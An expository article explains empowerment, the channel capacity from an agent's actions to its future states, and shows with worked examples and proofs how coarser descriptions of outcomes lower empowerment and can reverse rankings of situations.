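# Empowerment: measuring an agent's control over its future, and how the level of description changes the result

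## Background: actions, information and levels of description

Empowerment measures how much an agent, such as an animal, a person, a robot or a program, could change its own future. It is the largest amount of information, in bits, that the agent's actions can carry into the state of the world at a later time. The measure uses information theory, the mathematics of communication. Researchers use it to compare situations by the options they offer, without first naming a goal.

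A person alone in a room can leave the door open or shut, and every movement they make also stirs the dust in the air. If only the door counts, they can bring about two different futures. If the position of every speck of dust counts as well, the number is enormous, since a quick reach for the handle and a slow one leave the air in different states. The two counts differ only in which outcomes somebody has chosen to tell apart, and nobody can compute an empowerment value without making that choice.

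### Where the measure came from

Designers of adaptive systems usually write a new utility function, a rule that scores how good each situation is, for every task. In *Empowerment* (2005), Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, three computer scientists at the University of Hertfordshire, looked for a single function that would serve any agent. They started from things that creatures plausibly want more of. Sugar around a bacterium gives it time to reach other places, a chimpanzee's rank in its group gives it more choice of mates, and money in the bank lets a person do more things. Players of the board game Othello had similarly found that the player with more available moves, which they call mobility, is on average better off. The researchers summed up these examples with the motto "everything else being equal, keep your options open."

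The biological conjecture behind the motto is that organisms seek situations with many options. A single wrong action can kill an animal, and natural selection gives slow and sparse feedback because it works through deaths in populations that are often small. A general preference for such situations would give an animal guidance within its own lifetime. In *Empowerment*, a survey of the work that followed, Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) illustrate the idea with a corkscrew, which most people would rather own than not, even with no bottle to open. They also concede that the research so far does not conclusively support the conjecture. The measure does not depend on it, because one can compute how many options an agent has whether or not any organism seeks them.

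Counting available actions, as the Othello players did, is too crude a measure of control. *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, a companion paper by Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv from the same year, describes an agent with a hundred different actions that all produce the same perceived result, so it has no control. An agent that can reliably bring about either of two states it can tell apart has two futures to choose from, however few actions it has. A usable measure therefore has to count distinguishable results instead of actions. It also has to allow for chance, because the same action may lead to different results on different occasions.

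### The loop of sensing and acting

The standard model has three parts: the state of the world, the agent's sensor and the agent's action. In the room, the world state includes the door, the dust and everything else that could affect what happens next. The sensor covers what the person sees and feels, and the action is a movement of the body. At each time step, the sensor's reading depends on the current state of the world, and the agent picks an action based on that reading. The next state of the world depends on the current state and the action. An action can therefore affect a later reading only through its effect on the world.

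Empowerment concerns what the agent could do, which may differ from what it does. The calculation therefore leaves out the link from sensor to action and treats the agent as free to choose any action. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008), in *Keep Your Options Open*, compare this to removing the agent's controller and studying its body, the "empty shell" that remains. A person who keeps their door shut all year thus has the same empowerment as a neighbour in an identical room who opens theirs every morning.

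With the link cut, the path from action through world to sensor resembles a communication line. The agent sends an action, and a sensor reading arrives some steps later, perhaps garbled on the way. This similarity lets us use information theory, which engineers developed for telegraphs and telephones.

### Entropy, mutual information and channel capacity

The theory goes back to Shannon, in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948). Its basic quantity is entropy, which measures how uncertain an outcome is before anyone has seen it. For a variable X that takes each value x with probability p(x),

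H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x),

and the unit is the bit. Picture a switch with four positions, each of which lights its own lamp. If someone sets it to each position with probability ¼, the entropy of the choice is log₂ 4 = 2 bits, the number of yes-or-no answers needed to pin it down. If they favour some positions, with probabilities ½, ¼, ⅛ and ⅛, the entropy falls to 1.75 bits. If they always choose the same position it is zero, for there is nothing left to find out.

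Mutual information is the number of bits that knowledge of one variable gives, on average, about another. One takes the uncertainty about X and subtracts the uncertainty that remains once Y is known:

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y).

When the four-way switch works and all positions are equally likely, an observer can tell from the lamps which position was chosen. No uncertainty remains, so the mutual information is 2 − 0 = 2 bits. If a fault makes one of the four lamps light at random, whatever the position of the switch, the observer is still uncertain by 2 bits after seeing the lamps, and the mutual information is 2 − 2 = 0 bits.

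The faulty switch still lights the "right" lamp a quarter of the time by chance. Shannon did not count such chance matches as transmitted information. In his example, a line carries 1,000 binary symbols a second and one in a hundred arrives wrong. The line transmits about 919 bits a second, rather than 990, because the receiver does not know which symbols are wrong. When the noise is so bad that each symbol received is a coin toss, the line transmits no information, even though about 500 symbols a second still come out right.

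Mutual information depends on how often the sender uses each input. Channel capacity removes that dependence by taking the best case:

C = max I(X;Y), over all probability distributions p(x) of the input.

The working switch has a capacity of 2 bits, even if a particular user's habits convey only 1.75. Choosing all positions equally often does not always convey the most information. If the switch is rewired so that positions three and four light the same lamp, a user who chooses all four equally often conveys 1.5 bits, because the shared lamp comes on half the time. A user who chooses positions three and four each half as often as the other two lights the three lamps equally often and conveys log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits, which is the capacity. The faulty switch has a capacity of 0 because it conveys no information under any distribution of choices.

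Mutual information and capacity also differ in a way that matters for measuring control. Mutual information is symmetric, so the lamps are as informative about the switch as the switch is about the lamps. Capacity assumes that someone can set the input at will. A barometer reading carries information about tomorrow's weather, but moving the needle by hand doesn't affect the weather. Salge and colleagues therefore insist that the probabilities in an empowerment calculation describe what follows from intervening on the action, not merely what tends to accompany it.

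Shannon also proved that, with suitable coding, a sender can make errors as rare as desired at rates up to the capacity, but not above it. The proof relies on long messages spread over many uses of the channel, whereas a person crossing a room acts once. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) describes such a capacity as a statement about repeated uses, in the limit. An empowerment of 1 bit therefore means that the agent can reliably choose between two outcomes in a single attempt if the world has no noise, but not necessarily if it does.

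### Microstates, cells and coarse-graining

The vocabulary for levels of description comes from statistical mechanics, the branch of physics that explains how bulk matter behaves from the behaviour of its smallest parts. A microstate is a state in the finest description under consideration. For a gas, it gives the position and momentum of every molecule. A coarse-graining is a rule that sorts microstates into groups and records only which group a microstate is in. Each group is called a cell, or macrostate. The cells form a partition, which means that every microstate belongs to exactly one cell.

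The room can be cut down to a size where all this fits on a page. Let the door be open or shut, and let the dust have settled mostly on the left, in the middle or on the right. That makes six microstates. Suppose the person has six ways of moving about, each of which is certain to produce a different one of the six. Partitioning the microstates by the door, or alternatively by the dust, then gives different capacities from the person's movements to the recorded outcome:

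| What the description keeps | Cells | Capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Door and dust | six cells of one microstate each | log₂ 6 ≈ 2.58 bits |
| Door only | {open-left, open-middle, open-right}, {shut-left, shut-middle, shut-right} | 1 bit |
| Dust only | {open-left, shut-left}, {open-middle, shut-middle}, {open-right, shut-right} | log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits |

The door-only and dust-only descriptions are both coarser than the full one, but neither is a coarser version of the other, so descriptions can't all be ranked on a single scale from fine to coarse. Shalizi and Moore's *What Is a Macrostate?* makes the same point about physical measurements. The partition given by one set of observed variables can be finer than the partition given by another, coarser, or incomparable. Different sets can also give the same partition. For an ideal gas with a fixed number of molecules, pressure and volume give the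 same partition of the microstates as temperature and entropy.

This scheme also covers sensors. Shalizi and Moore treat an observation of limited precision as a function that gives many microstates the same reading, and the microstates that share a reading form a cell. A camera that shows the door but is too blurred to show the dust gives the door-only partition.

Physicists have long argued over whether such partitions are more than a convenience. The question is hardest for physical entropy, which depends on the partition yet seems to govern what real objects do. Shalizi and Moore point out that if entropy were purely subjective, an ice cube would melt when somebody became ignorant enough about it, which is absurd. *Gibbs and Boltzmann Entropy in Classical and Quantum Mechanics* (2019) grants that different physicists may choose different variables and scales, but argues that the resulting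 entropy is still an objective answer to a question that interests human beings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Statistical Mechanics* (2023) discusses Boltzmann's method, which divides the possible states of a particle into a grid of cells, and concludes that none of the proposed justifications for the grid is entirely satisfactory.

The 2019 reply only partly settles the question for empowerment. Once the cells are fixed, it is an objective fact about the room that the person has 1 bit of control over the door. But the reply gives no reason to prefer the door's cells to the dust's.

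The data-processing inequality constrains every such choice. It states that processing an output cannot increase the information it carries about the input, provided the processing uses only the output. For example, cropping, blurring or enhancing a photograph of the room may lose information about how the person moved, but cannot add any.

### Why the choice arises at once

While still defining empowerment, its inventors, Klyubin and colleagues, asked whether turning a page with the left hand differs from turning it with the right. They answered that it depends on which effects one observes. If only the visible page counts, the two actions have the same result, but if the feeling and sight of the moving hand also count, the results differ. They also describe a neurosurgeon who notices that a patient can make a particular neuron fire. If the patient never perceives the effect, directly or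 indirectly, the patient will never know of this control.

They defined what an agent does solely by what the agent itself perceives, setting aside any influence it might appear to have from a "god's eye view". This gives the calculation a definite list of outcomes, but it also makes the result depend on the agent's sensor, as a small simulation in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* shows. An agent on an endless square grid can step to a neighbouring square or stay put. In five steps it can reach 61 squares, so its empowerment is log₂ 61 ≈ 5.93 bits. The simulation then adds a box that the agent can push. When the sensor covered only the agent's own position, empowerment stayed at 5.93 bits everywhere on the grid. When it also covered the box's position, empowerment near the box rose to as much as 7.79 bits, because routes that end on the same square can leave the box in different places.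 When the box could not move, empowerment ranged from 5.86 to 5.93 bits whether or not the sensor covered the box. In this simulation, a more detailed description raised empowerment only where the agent's actions could change the added detail.

Recent papers tend to define empowerment so that the user must specify which outcomes count. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) notes that an agent need not care about its entire future state, and uses a matrix to pick out the components that count. In *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026), a study of what makes something an agent, the value depends on a starting state, a number of steps and an explicit function of the final state. Definitions also differ in whether they count only the final state. The 2005 definition reads the outcome at one moment, after the last action, whereas *Goal Revelation as a Bridge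 Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* counts the whole path that leads there. Opening a door and shutting it again is therefore different from never touching it if the path counts, but the same if only the door's final position counts.

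## What empowerment measures and how it is computed

### The formula

An agent starts in a state s and takes n actions in a row, and someone then records the outcome. The agent's n-step empowerment in s is the capacity of the channel from its sequence of actions to that outcome:

Eₙ(s) = max I(Aⁿ; Y | s), over all probability distributions p(aⁿ) of the sequence.

Aⁿ is the sequence of n actions, and Y is the state of the world n steps after the start, as the chosen description records it. The number n is the horizon. For any particular way of choosing sequences, the mutual information is

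I(Aⁿ; Y | s) = Σ p(aⁿ) p(y | s, aⁿ) log₂ [ p(y | s, aⁿ) / p(y | s) ].

The sum runs over all sequences and outcomes, and p(y | s) is the overall chance of outcome y when the agent mixes its sequences in that way. The logarithm is large when a sequence makes an outcome much more likely than it is overall. If each outcome has the same chance whichever sequence the agent picks, the fraction is always 1, its logarithm is 0, and the agent has no empowerment.

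Klyubin and colleagues first wrote the formula for a sensor reading and did not specify the starting state. Later papers usually include it, as *A Bellman Optimality Equation for Plasticity* (2026) does. The starting state matters because the same movement can have different effects in different places. For example, a step to the left has no effect if a wall is in the way. The best mixture of sequences can therefore change from state to state, so an agent that does not know its starting state can do no better on average than one that does, and may do worse.

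The maximum is taken over probability distributions over whole action sequences, which allows more than choosing each action independently. Suppose an agent on a line can step left, step right or stay. In two steps it can reach five places, and if it picks one sequence for each place and uses the five equally often, it conveys log₂ 5 ≈ 2.32 bits. It could not do this by choosing the two steps independently, because reaching each end a fifth of the time would then mean finishing back where it started at least two fifths of the time.

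The probabilities p(y | s, aⁿ) must describe what results when the agent sets its actions at will. Klyubin and colleagues ensure this by imagining that the agent picks its actions using a source of randomness unconnected with anything else in the world. Suppose a person gets up to shut the door whenever a draught stirs the dust. Their movements are correlated with the dust's, but only because the draught causes both. If a die decides when they get up, any remaining correlation must come from their movements affecting the dust.

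*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* treats the best mixture of sequences purely as a device for scoring the starting state, not as a forecast of behaviour. *Scaling Empowered Agents* (Ji, Lin and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes potential empowerment, which is the maximum and belongs to the starting state, from effective empowerment, which is the number of bits that one particular way of choosing conveys. Salge and colleagues point out that even a robot built to seek empowerment would not act out the best mixture. It would use the empowerment values to decide which state to head for.

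### Counting outcomes in a world without chance

In a deterministic world each sequence of actions has exactly one outcome, and the formula reduces to a count. Because mutual information is symmetric, one can write it as H(Y) − H(Y | Aⁿ). The second term is zero, since the sequence settles the outcome. What remains is the entropy of the outcome, which is greatest when all reachable outcomes are equally likely. The agent can always arrange this by picking one sequence for each reachable outcome and using those sequences equally often. If it can reach N distinct outcomes, then

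Eₙ(s) = log₂ N.

In the open grid of the box experiment, the agent's five actions allow 5⁵ = 3,125 sequences of five steps. The agent can reach every square up to five moves away, because it can use up spare steps by staying where it is. Four squares are one move away, eight are two moves away, and so on up to twenty at five moves. With the starting square, this makes 1 + 4 + 8 + 12 + 16 + 20 = 61 squares, so the empowerment is log₂ 61 ≈ 5.93 bits. For n steps the number of squares is 2n² + 2n + 1, so doubling a long horizon roughly quadruples it and adds about 2 bits of empowerment.

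Only one of the 3,125 sequences ends five squares to the right, while many end back at the start. An agent that picked sequences uniformly at random would rarely reach the far squares. The best mixture favours sequences that end on squares few other sequences reach, so that the agent ends on each square with probability 1/61.

If walls seal the agent into a single square, it still has five actions and 3,125 sequences, but every sequence leaves it where it was. There is only one outcome, so its empowerment is log₂ 1 = 0 bits.

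Between these extremes lies the maze that Klyubin and colleagues studied in 2005. It had 10 × 10 squares, with walls between some of them, and the agent's sensor reported its position. They calculated the empowerment of every square at four horizons. Undoing the logarithm turns their values back into numbers of squares:

| Horizon | Empowerment, lowest to highest | Squares within reach in the maze | Squares within reach on an open grid |
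|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 1 to 2.32 bits | 2 to 5 | 5 |
| 2 steps | 1.58 to 3.70 bits | 3 to 13 | 13 |
| 5 steps | 3.46 to 5.52 bits | 11 to 46 | 61 |
| 10 steps | 4.50 to 6.41 bits | about 23 to 85 | 221 |

At a horizon of one step, empowerment is lowest in dead ends, where the agent can only stay or go back. The best-placed squares have as much empowerment as squares on an open grid at horizons of up to two steps, but less at longer horizons because of the walls.

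The researchers then compared each square's ten-step empowerment with the average length of the shortest paths from it to all the others, a measure of how central the square is. Squares with higher empowerment tended to have shorter average paths, which suggested that a calculation with a limited horizon can reflect a property of the whole maze. The evidence is thin, because it comes from one small maze in which a well-placed agent could reach 85 of the 100 squares in ten steps. Salge and colleagues report similar results from later work on other simple worlds, but add that nobody has worked out when the relationship holds. Changing a region just beyond the horizon would not change the empowerment value.

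Empowerment and centrality would also diverge if a predator entered the maze. Average distance does not account for the predator, but empowerment can if we model death as a state in which all actions have the same effect, because such a state has zero empowerment.

### Why equal use of all actions is not enough

The maximum is needed because the mutual information for an agent that uses all its actions equally often, though simpler to calculate, can understate the agent's control. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (Jung, Polani and Stone, 2012) describes an agent with 100 actions, 99 of which lead to the same state and one to a different state. With equal use, the outcome is almost always the first state, and the mutual information is only about 0.08 bits, close to the 0 bits of an agent whose actions all have the same effect. Yet this agent can choose between two futures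 with certainty. Its capacity is log₂ 2 = 1 bit, reached when it uses the unusual action half the time and divides the other half among the remaining 99 in any way.

Longer horizons widen the gap between the mutual information when all action sequences are used equally and the channel capacity. Jung and colleagues describe a world of three states and two actions, where one state is a trap that the agent can never leave. In another state the two actions lead to different results, so with a horizon of one step both measures give 1 bit. With five steps there are 32 sequences, and a large share of them end in the trap, so the mutual information under equal use falls to about 0.19 bits. The capacity stays at 1 bit because the agent can still choose between two distinct outcomes.

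This robustness also limits how capacity can be interpreted. Capacity fully counts an option that only one action sequence in thousands would bring about, even if the agent is unlikely to find that sequence. Estimating what an agent will probably achieve therefore requires a different quantity.

### Noise and the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm

When one sequence can lead to several outcomes, counting no longer works and the best mixture is seldom obvious. Researchers usually find it with an algorithm that Blahut and Arimoto published separately in 1972. It starts with a guess and improves it in rounds:

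1. Give every sequence the same probability. Other starting points also work, as long as no sequence has probability zero, because the algorithm can never revive it.
2. For each sequence, calculate how far its outcomes stand out from those of the current mixture: d(aⁿ) = Σ p(y | s, aⁿ) log₂ [ p(y | s, aⁿ) / p(y | s) ], summed over the outcomes y.
3. Multiply the probability of each sequence by 2 to the power d, then divide all the results by their total so that they add up to 1.
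4. Recalculate d for the new mixture. Its average over the sequences is the current estimate of empowerment. Repeat from step 3 until the estimate barely changes.

For the 100 actions, one round is enough. The unusual action leads to a state that comes up once in 100 times, so step 3 multiplies its probability by 100. The other actions lead to a state that comes up 99 times in 100, so their probabilities hardly change. After the division, the unusual action has probability ½ and the others share the rest.

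Noise makes the search longer. Suppose a shut door has a worn button, and each press has an even chance of moving the door to its other position and otherwise does nothing. The agent has one step and can either press or wait. If it does each half the time, the door ends up open a quarter of the time. The value of d is then 0.415 bits for waiting and 0.208 bits for pressing, so the algorithm shifts probability towards waiting. The share of presses falls from 50% to 46%, then to 44%, and approaches 40%. The mutual information rises from 0.311 to 0.317, then to 0.320, and approaches 0.322 bits, which is the agent's empowerment. With a reliable button, it would be 1 bit. Pressing is chosen less often than waiting because half of all presses leave the door shut, and an observer can't distinguish them from waiting.

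Jung and colleagues applied the algorithm to a larger noisy world, a standard test problem for learning programs. A taxi drives around a 5 × 5 grid, picks up a passenger at one of four marked places and takes them to another. Each move has a 20% chance of going in a random direction. Three-step empowerment in the states they mapped ranged from about 2.2 to 4.0 bits. It was generally higher in the centre than in the corners, and it rose within two steps of a waiting passenger or, once the passenger was aboard, within two steps of the destination. These places matter for the taxi's job, although the researchers had given the program no goal. But the description of the world they gave it included the passenger's location and destination. If it had covered only the taxi's position, picking up the passenger would not in itself have changed the recorded outcome.

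The algorithm converges to the exact value but takes a lot of computation. It treats every sequence separately, and the number of sequences grows exponentially with their length. The grid agent has 3,125 sequences of five steps and almost ten million of ten steps. Where states vary continuously, the sum in step 2 becomes an integral, which Jung and colleagues approximate with random samples. The work in each round then grows with the square of the number of sequences. The calculation also requires a model of how the world responds to actions and a separate run for every starting state of interest. For these reasons, Ji and colleagues conclude that the algorithm cannot give exact values in worlds described by many variables.

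### Fixed sequences and responsive policies

So far the agent has chosen all its actions before the first step and carried them out without observing the results, which engineers call open-loop control. With a closed-loop policy, the agent picks each action after observing what has happened so far. Klyubin and colleagues noted in 2008 that their measure was open-loop, and that including feedback was possible but would make the measure harder to compute.

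The worn button shows the difference when the agent has two steps. An agent that doesn't look at the door between steps gains nothing from the second step. Two presses leave the door open half the time, just as one press does, because the second press may shut it again, so the agent's empowerment stays at 0.32 bits. An agent that looks after the first press, and presses again only if the door is still shut, ends with an open door three quarters of the time. If the input to the channel is the choice of policy, this agent's empowerment is 0.56 bits.

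Capdepuy (2010), in *Informational Principles of Perception-Action Loops and Collective Behaviours*, extended the theory to feedback with a quantity called directed information. Plain mutual information fails here for the reason that the person in the draughty room illustrated. Once actions respond to the world, they carry information about events that they did not cause. Directed information takes the steps in order. At each one, it counts only what the actions so far reveal about the new state beyond what the earlier states already revealed:

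I(Aⁿ → Sⁿ) = Σ I(A₁, …, Aₜ; Sₜ | S₀, …, Sₜ₋₁), summed over the steps t = 1 to n.

Closed-loop empowerment is the maximum of this sum over all policies. This form covers the whole trajectory instead of only the endpoint. It is never lower than the open-loop value, because a fixed action sequence is a policy that ignores observations. In a deterministic world, the agent learns nothing from observing that it could not have worked out beforehand, so the two values are equal if they are measured over the same outcomes.

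Gregor, Rezende and Wierstra (2016), in *Variational Intrinsic Control*, built a world in which feedback makes a drastic difference, though Salge and colleagues had expected it to matter little in most situations. A narrow corridor leads to an open area patterned like a chessboard. On squares of one colour only moves to the left and right are safe, and on the other colour only moves up and down. A wrong move sends the agent to a trap from which it rarely escapes. Even correct moves sometimes have no effect, so an agent that acts without observing soon loses track of the colour it is standing on.

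The researchers calculated open-loop empowerment exactly for horizons of one to six steps. It was low in the open area and fell as the horizon grew, so an agent guided by it would stay in the corridor. An agent that observes its surroundings can always make a safe move, and the researchers' learning program reached different parts of the area.

They also compared the two approaches on ordinary grids where the world pushed the agent in a random direction after each step. On a 25 × 25 grid divided into four rooms, an agent with 25 steps could reach the equivalent of 4.7 distinguishable places with fixed sequences (about 2.2 bits) and 45.9 with responsive policies (about 5.5 bits). On an open 6 × 6 grid with six steps, it could reach 2.7 and 5.8 places. These numbers come from a learning program, so part of the gap may reflect how well each agent learned. The values for the chessboard world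 are exact, and they are enough to show that the two approaches can differ substantially when the world is noisy and mistakes have serious consequences, contrary to the expectation of little difference.

More recent work often starts from the closed-loop form. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025) uses directed information because it is more general, and takes the maximum over a specified set of agents. The value then depends on which agents are in the set as well as on how outcomes are described. Ji and colleagues also use closed-loop policies, and note that earlier papers differ on whether the channel's input should be a single action, a sequence of actions or a policy.

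### Influence without attainment

An agent can have a large influence on the world without being able to get what it wants. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* describes a person who has three steps to attain one of four goals, and a robot that decides which controls will work. The robot can activate a board of seven switches that have nothing to do with any goal. At each step the person can flip one switch or do nothing, which gives 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 possible histories and an empowerment of 9 bits. The robot can instead disable the board and let the person act on the goals. The person can then attain any of the four goals at any of the three steps, or none at all, which gives 13 histories and an empowerment of about 3.7 bits. A robot designed to maximise the person's empowerment would therefore activate the switches, even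 though they cannot help the person attain a goal.

The paper counts whole histories, but counting only final states gives the same ranking. The board can end in 64 positions, or 6 bits, while the person with access to the goals has five possible endings, or 2.32 bits. The board ranks higher because the description of the world includes the switches. A description that recorded only which goal the person had attained would give the board 0 bits.

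Even with the switches left out, empowerment does not measure success, because it does not depend on which action leads to which outcome. Suppose each of two buttons achieves a different goal, and someone secretly swaps the wires. The number of distinguishable outcomes is the same, so empowerment is unchanged, but a person who presses the button they are used to now gets the wrong result every time. This is defensible, since a person who learned of the swap could still attain either goal by pressing the other button. Goal-based measures, such as capability-based power, instead capture how likely the person is to succeed given how they would actually pursue each goal.

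## Describing outcomes more coarsely

If the description leaves out the switches, the switchboard's empowerment falls to zero. This is the simplest kind of coarse-graining, in which only the description of the outcome loses detail, while the starting state, the available actions and the way the world works stay the same. Coarse-graining of this kind can never increase empowerment.

### Why empowerment cannot rise

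Let X be the microstate n steps after the start and Y the cell that contains it. The agent's actions influence X, and the coarse-graining determines Y from X alone. Someone who knows X therefore learns nothing more about the actions from Y, so I(Aⁿ; Y | X, s) = 0.

Now add up what X and Y together reveal about the actions. One can start with X and then add Y, or start with Y and then add X, and the total has to be the same:

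I(Aⁿ; X | s) + I(Aⁿ; Y | X, s) = I(Aⁿ; Y | s) + I(Aⁿ; X | Y, s).

The second term on the left is zero, so

I(Aⁿ; X | s) − I(Aⁿ; Y | s) = I(Aⁿ; X | Y, s).

The right-hand side is the additional information the microstate gives about the actions once the cell is known. Mutual information is never negative, so the microstate gives at least as much information about the actions as the cell does. This is the data-processing inequality, and it holds for every probability distribution over action sequences.

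Empowerment is a maximum over mixtures, and the best mixture for the cells may differ from the best one for the microstates, so the proof needs one more step. Let q be a best mixture for the cells. Under q, the microstate conveys at least as much as the cell. The best mixture for the microstates conveys at least as much through them as q does. The coarse value therefore cannot exceed the fine one.

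The agent on the open grid, which can reach 61 squares in five steps, illustrates the change of mixture. Suppose the report gives only the column in which the agent ends up. Under the best mixture for squares, the agent ends on each of the 61 equally often, so it ends in the middle column, which has eleven reachable squares, eleven times as often as in either outermost column, which has one. This mixture conveys 3.19 bits about the column. If the agent instead spreads its outcomes evenly over the eleven columns, it conveys log₂ 11 ≈ 3.46 bits, which is its empowerment under the coarser report. Adjusting the mixture recovers part of the loss, but it can never raise empowerment above its value under the finer report.

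The proof assumes that the coarse report depends only on the microstate, which is easy to get wrong. *Prediction and Empowerment* (Csaky, 2026), a working draft, derives the inequality for sensors on the conditions that actions reach the sensor only through the state of the world and that the sensor's settings follow a fixed schedule. If a person can open or close their eyes but can't change the room, a "fine" description that covers every speck of dust but leaves out the eyelids gives 0 bits, while what the person sees gives 1 bit. The theorem still holds because what the person sees is a coarse-graining of the room and the eyelids together, not of the room alone, and a description of both gives at least 1 bit.

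The comparison also requires the same choice of actions at both levels. Effective information measures how much a system's current state reveals about its next state when the current state is set at random. It uses a different set of inputs at each level, so it can rise when the description becomes coarser.

An older result, Blackwell's theorem, gives a guarantee about payoffs as well as bits. Rauh, Banerjee and colleagues (2017), in *Coarse-graining and the Blackwell Order*, consider somebody who sees a channel's output and must make a decision whose payoff depends on the input. Here, that would be an observer who sees the outcome and responds to what the agent did. By the theorem, one record is at least as good as another for every possible payoff and every mixture of inputs exactly when one can produce the second record by processing the first, possibly with added randomness. The researchers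 call this processing garbling. A cell is a garbled microstate, so no observer does better by seeing cells instead of microstates, whatever the payoff. The theorem covers sensors that make random errors as well as sensors that only blur.

The guarantee applies only to the output. In an example by Rauh and colleagues, treating two of a channel's three inputs as the same raises the best expected payoff in one decision problem from ⅜ to ½, but combining inputs this way cannot raise the channel's capacity.

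### When a coarser report loses nothing

Empowerment stays the same exactly when, under some mixture that is optimal for the microstates, the cell carries as much information about the actions as the microstate does, so that I(Aⁿ; X | Y, s) = 0. If such a mixture exists, the cells convey the whole of the fine value. Conversely, if the two values are equal, the mixture q that is optimal for the cells also conveys the full fine value through the microstates, so it is optimal for them too and loses no information in the coarser description.

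A coarser description leaves empowerment unchanged if at least one optimal mixture of actions loses no information, even if other optimal mixtures lose all of it. For example, a panel has two lamps and four buttons. Two buttons turn the left lamp on or off and leave the right lamp to chance, and the other two do the reverse. If the report covers both lamps, the agent's empowerment is 1 bit, because the outcome has at most 2 bits of entropy and chance always accounts for one of them. The agent can convey this bit with either lamp's buttons alone. If the report covers only the left lamp, the right lamp's buttons convey nothing, but the agent can still convey 1 bit with the left lamp's buttons, so its empowerment is unchanged.

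A cell loses no information about the action if every microstate in it gives the same evidence about which action was taken. Suppose a player aims a dart at the left or right half of a board divided into four vertical strips of equal width. When the player aims left, the dart hits each left strip 40% of the time and each right strip 10% of the time, and these percentages are swapped when the player aims right. The player's empowerment is 0.28 bits. A hit in either left strip is four times as likely when the player aims left as when the player aims right, so an observer learns nothing more about the aim from knowing which of the two strips the dart hit. The same is true of the two right strips. Recording only which half of the board the dart hit therefore keeps all 0.28 bits.

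Now suppose that the strips are alternately black and white, and the report gives only the colour. Either aim produces black half the time, so empowerment is 0. Both reports divide the four strips into two pairs, but the earlier one loses no empowerment and this one loses all of it. In a noisy world, then, the loss depends on which microstates share a cell, not only on the number of cells.

Engineers use this to shorten a channel's list of outputs. *Greedy-Merge Degrading has Optimal Power-Law* (2017) analyses a procedure that repeatedly merges the two outputs whose merger loses the least mutual information, until the list is short enough. This does not always give the best final list, but the paper proves that the loss follows the best possible power law. Empowerment is more complicated because the agent can change its mixture after each merger.

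### How much a coarser report can lose

Csaky's draft also gives an upper limit on the loss. It calls the capacity from actions to the cells of a chosen description quotient empowerment, after the mathematical term for a set whose members have been sorted into groups. The limit is the largest uncertainty about the microstate that can remain once the cell is known:

fine empowerment − coarse empowerment ≤ max H(X | Y, s), over all mixtures of action sequences.

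The proof starts with a mixture that is optimal for the microstates. If the agent keeps this mixture, switching to the coarser report loses I(Aⁿ; X | Y, s). This loss cannot exceed H(X | Y, s), the uncertainty about the microstate that remains after the coarser report, because learning the microstate cannot give more information about the actions than about the microstate itself. Adjusting the mixture to suit the cells cannot increase the loss. Csaky discloses that a language model drafted candidate proofs for the paper, but this one is short enough to check by hand. Geiger and Kubin (2012) had already derived the corresponding limit for a fixed distribution of inputs in *Signal Enhancement as Minimization of Relevant Information Loss*.

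The uncertainty within a cell is at most the logarithm of the number of reachable microstates in it. If no cell contains more than eight reachable microstates, the coarser description lowers empowerment by at most 3 bits.

Csaky's version also covers pairs of descriptions where neither is a coarser version of the other. In the room with six microstates, knowing how the dust lies leaves up to 1 bit of uncertainty about the door, so empowerment over the door can exceed empowerment over the dust by at most 1 bit. Knowing the door's position leaves up to 1.58 bits of uncertainty about the dust, so empowerment over the door can fall short of empowerment over the dust by at most 1.58 bits. In fact it falls short by 0.58 bits.

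The limit can be far above the actual loss. Geiger and Kubin split the information that a processing step discards into a part that is relevant to some variable of interest and a part that is not. With the agent's actions as the variable of interest, the split is

H(X | Y, s) = I(Aⁿ; X | Y, s) + H(X | Y, Aⁿ, s).

The first term on the right is the loss for a given mixture. The second is the uncertainty due to chance, which would remain even if one knew the actions. When the report gives only which half of the dartboard the dart hit, an observer has 1 bit of uncertainty about which strip it hit. All of that uncertainty comes from the scatter of the throw, so the loss is 0.

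In a deterministic world the actions settle the microstate, so the second term disappears and all the discarded detail is relevant. The loss then follows from counting. If the agent can reach N microstates that lie in M cells,

loss = log₂ N − log₂ M = log₂ (N / M).

The agent whose report gives only its column loses log₂(61/11) ≈ 2.47 bits. The loss here depends only on the average number of reachable microstates per reachable cell, not on how evenly they are spread. For example, an agent with eight reachable microstates in two cells loses 2 bits whether the cells hold four each or seven and one.

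*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* notes that a path includes its final state. Reporting only the final state therefore coarse-grains the path, which accounts for the 3-bit difference between the switchboard's values for histories and for final positions.

### Rankings can reverse

When researchers compare situations by their empowerment, the order of the values often matters more than their size. Describing outcomes more coarsely lowers the values of different starting states by different amounts, which can change the order.

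Suppose that in state x a person is locked in a dusty room with a window they cannot open, but they can arrange the dust in any of eight patterns. In state y the person is in a spotless room where they can open or close the door and the window, which gives four possible outcomes. The fine description covers the dust, the door and the window, and the coarse one omits the dust.

| Starting state | Reachable microstates | Reachable cells | Fine empowerment | Coarse empowerment |
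|---|---|---|---|---|
| x: locked in with the dust | 8 | 1 | 3 bits | 0 bits |
| y: door and window work | 4 | 4 | 2 bits | 2 bits |

A robot that steers people towards high empowerment would lock them in with the dust if it used the fine description, but would let them use the door and window if it used the coarse one. Similarly, the preference of the robot at the switchboard depends on whether the description includes the switches.

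A result in Csaky's draft limits how much can be lost through such disagreements. Suppose someone picks the best option by one measure, but a second measure is the one that matters. On the second measure, their choice falls short of the best option by at most the spread of the differences between the two measures across all options. Csaky states this for scores between 0 and 1, but the proof also works for scores in bits. The coarser report lowers empowerment by 3 bits in state x and by nothing in state y, so the spread is 3 bits. Choosing x gives up 2 bits of control over the door and window, which is within that limit. If the report had lowered empowerment by the same number of bits in every state, the spread would have been zero and the states would have kept their order.

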